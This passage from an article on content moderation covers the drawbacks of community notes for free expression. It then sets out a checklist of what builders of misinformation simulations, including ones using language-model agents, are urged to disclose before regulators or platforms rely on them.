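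Notes can also create problems for free expression. The Oversight Board warns that dominant political, ethnic or linguistic groups could use them to marginalise minorities. Mündges complains that partisans can block an accurate note by refusing to rate it helpful. He calls this censorship, which is too strong a word for withholding a label, but it means the most divisive rumours may be the least likely to be corrected.

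### What a simulation should disclose

Before a platform or regulator uses a simulation to justify a rule, the people who built it should publish:

1. The outcome they counted, such as reposts or views.
2. Which effects they assumed and which the simulation produced.
3. The delay and coverage they assumed, with results for the delays and coverage that platforms achieve in practice.
4. The cost of mistakes, including how many true posts the measure would affect and for how long.
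5. Whose behaviour the data leave out. The WhatsApp model covered public political groups, although most conversations on the app are private.
6. Any result that the rules make inevitable. If nobody in the model ever loses interest, for example, slowing a rumour can't stop it.
7. For language-model agents, the exact model and prompts, how often the agents refused to act, and the results of matching runs without the measure.
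8. How much the results vary between runs, and when someone changes the settings, the wording of the prompts or the language model.
9. A comparison with a measure that a platform really introduced, using data that played no part in building the simulation.

Few simulations could meet the last requirement today, because the platforms keep most of the necessary data private. The platforms could change that by publishing the results of their own tests, including tests of measures that didn't work.
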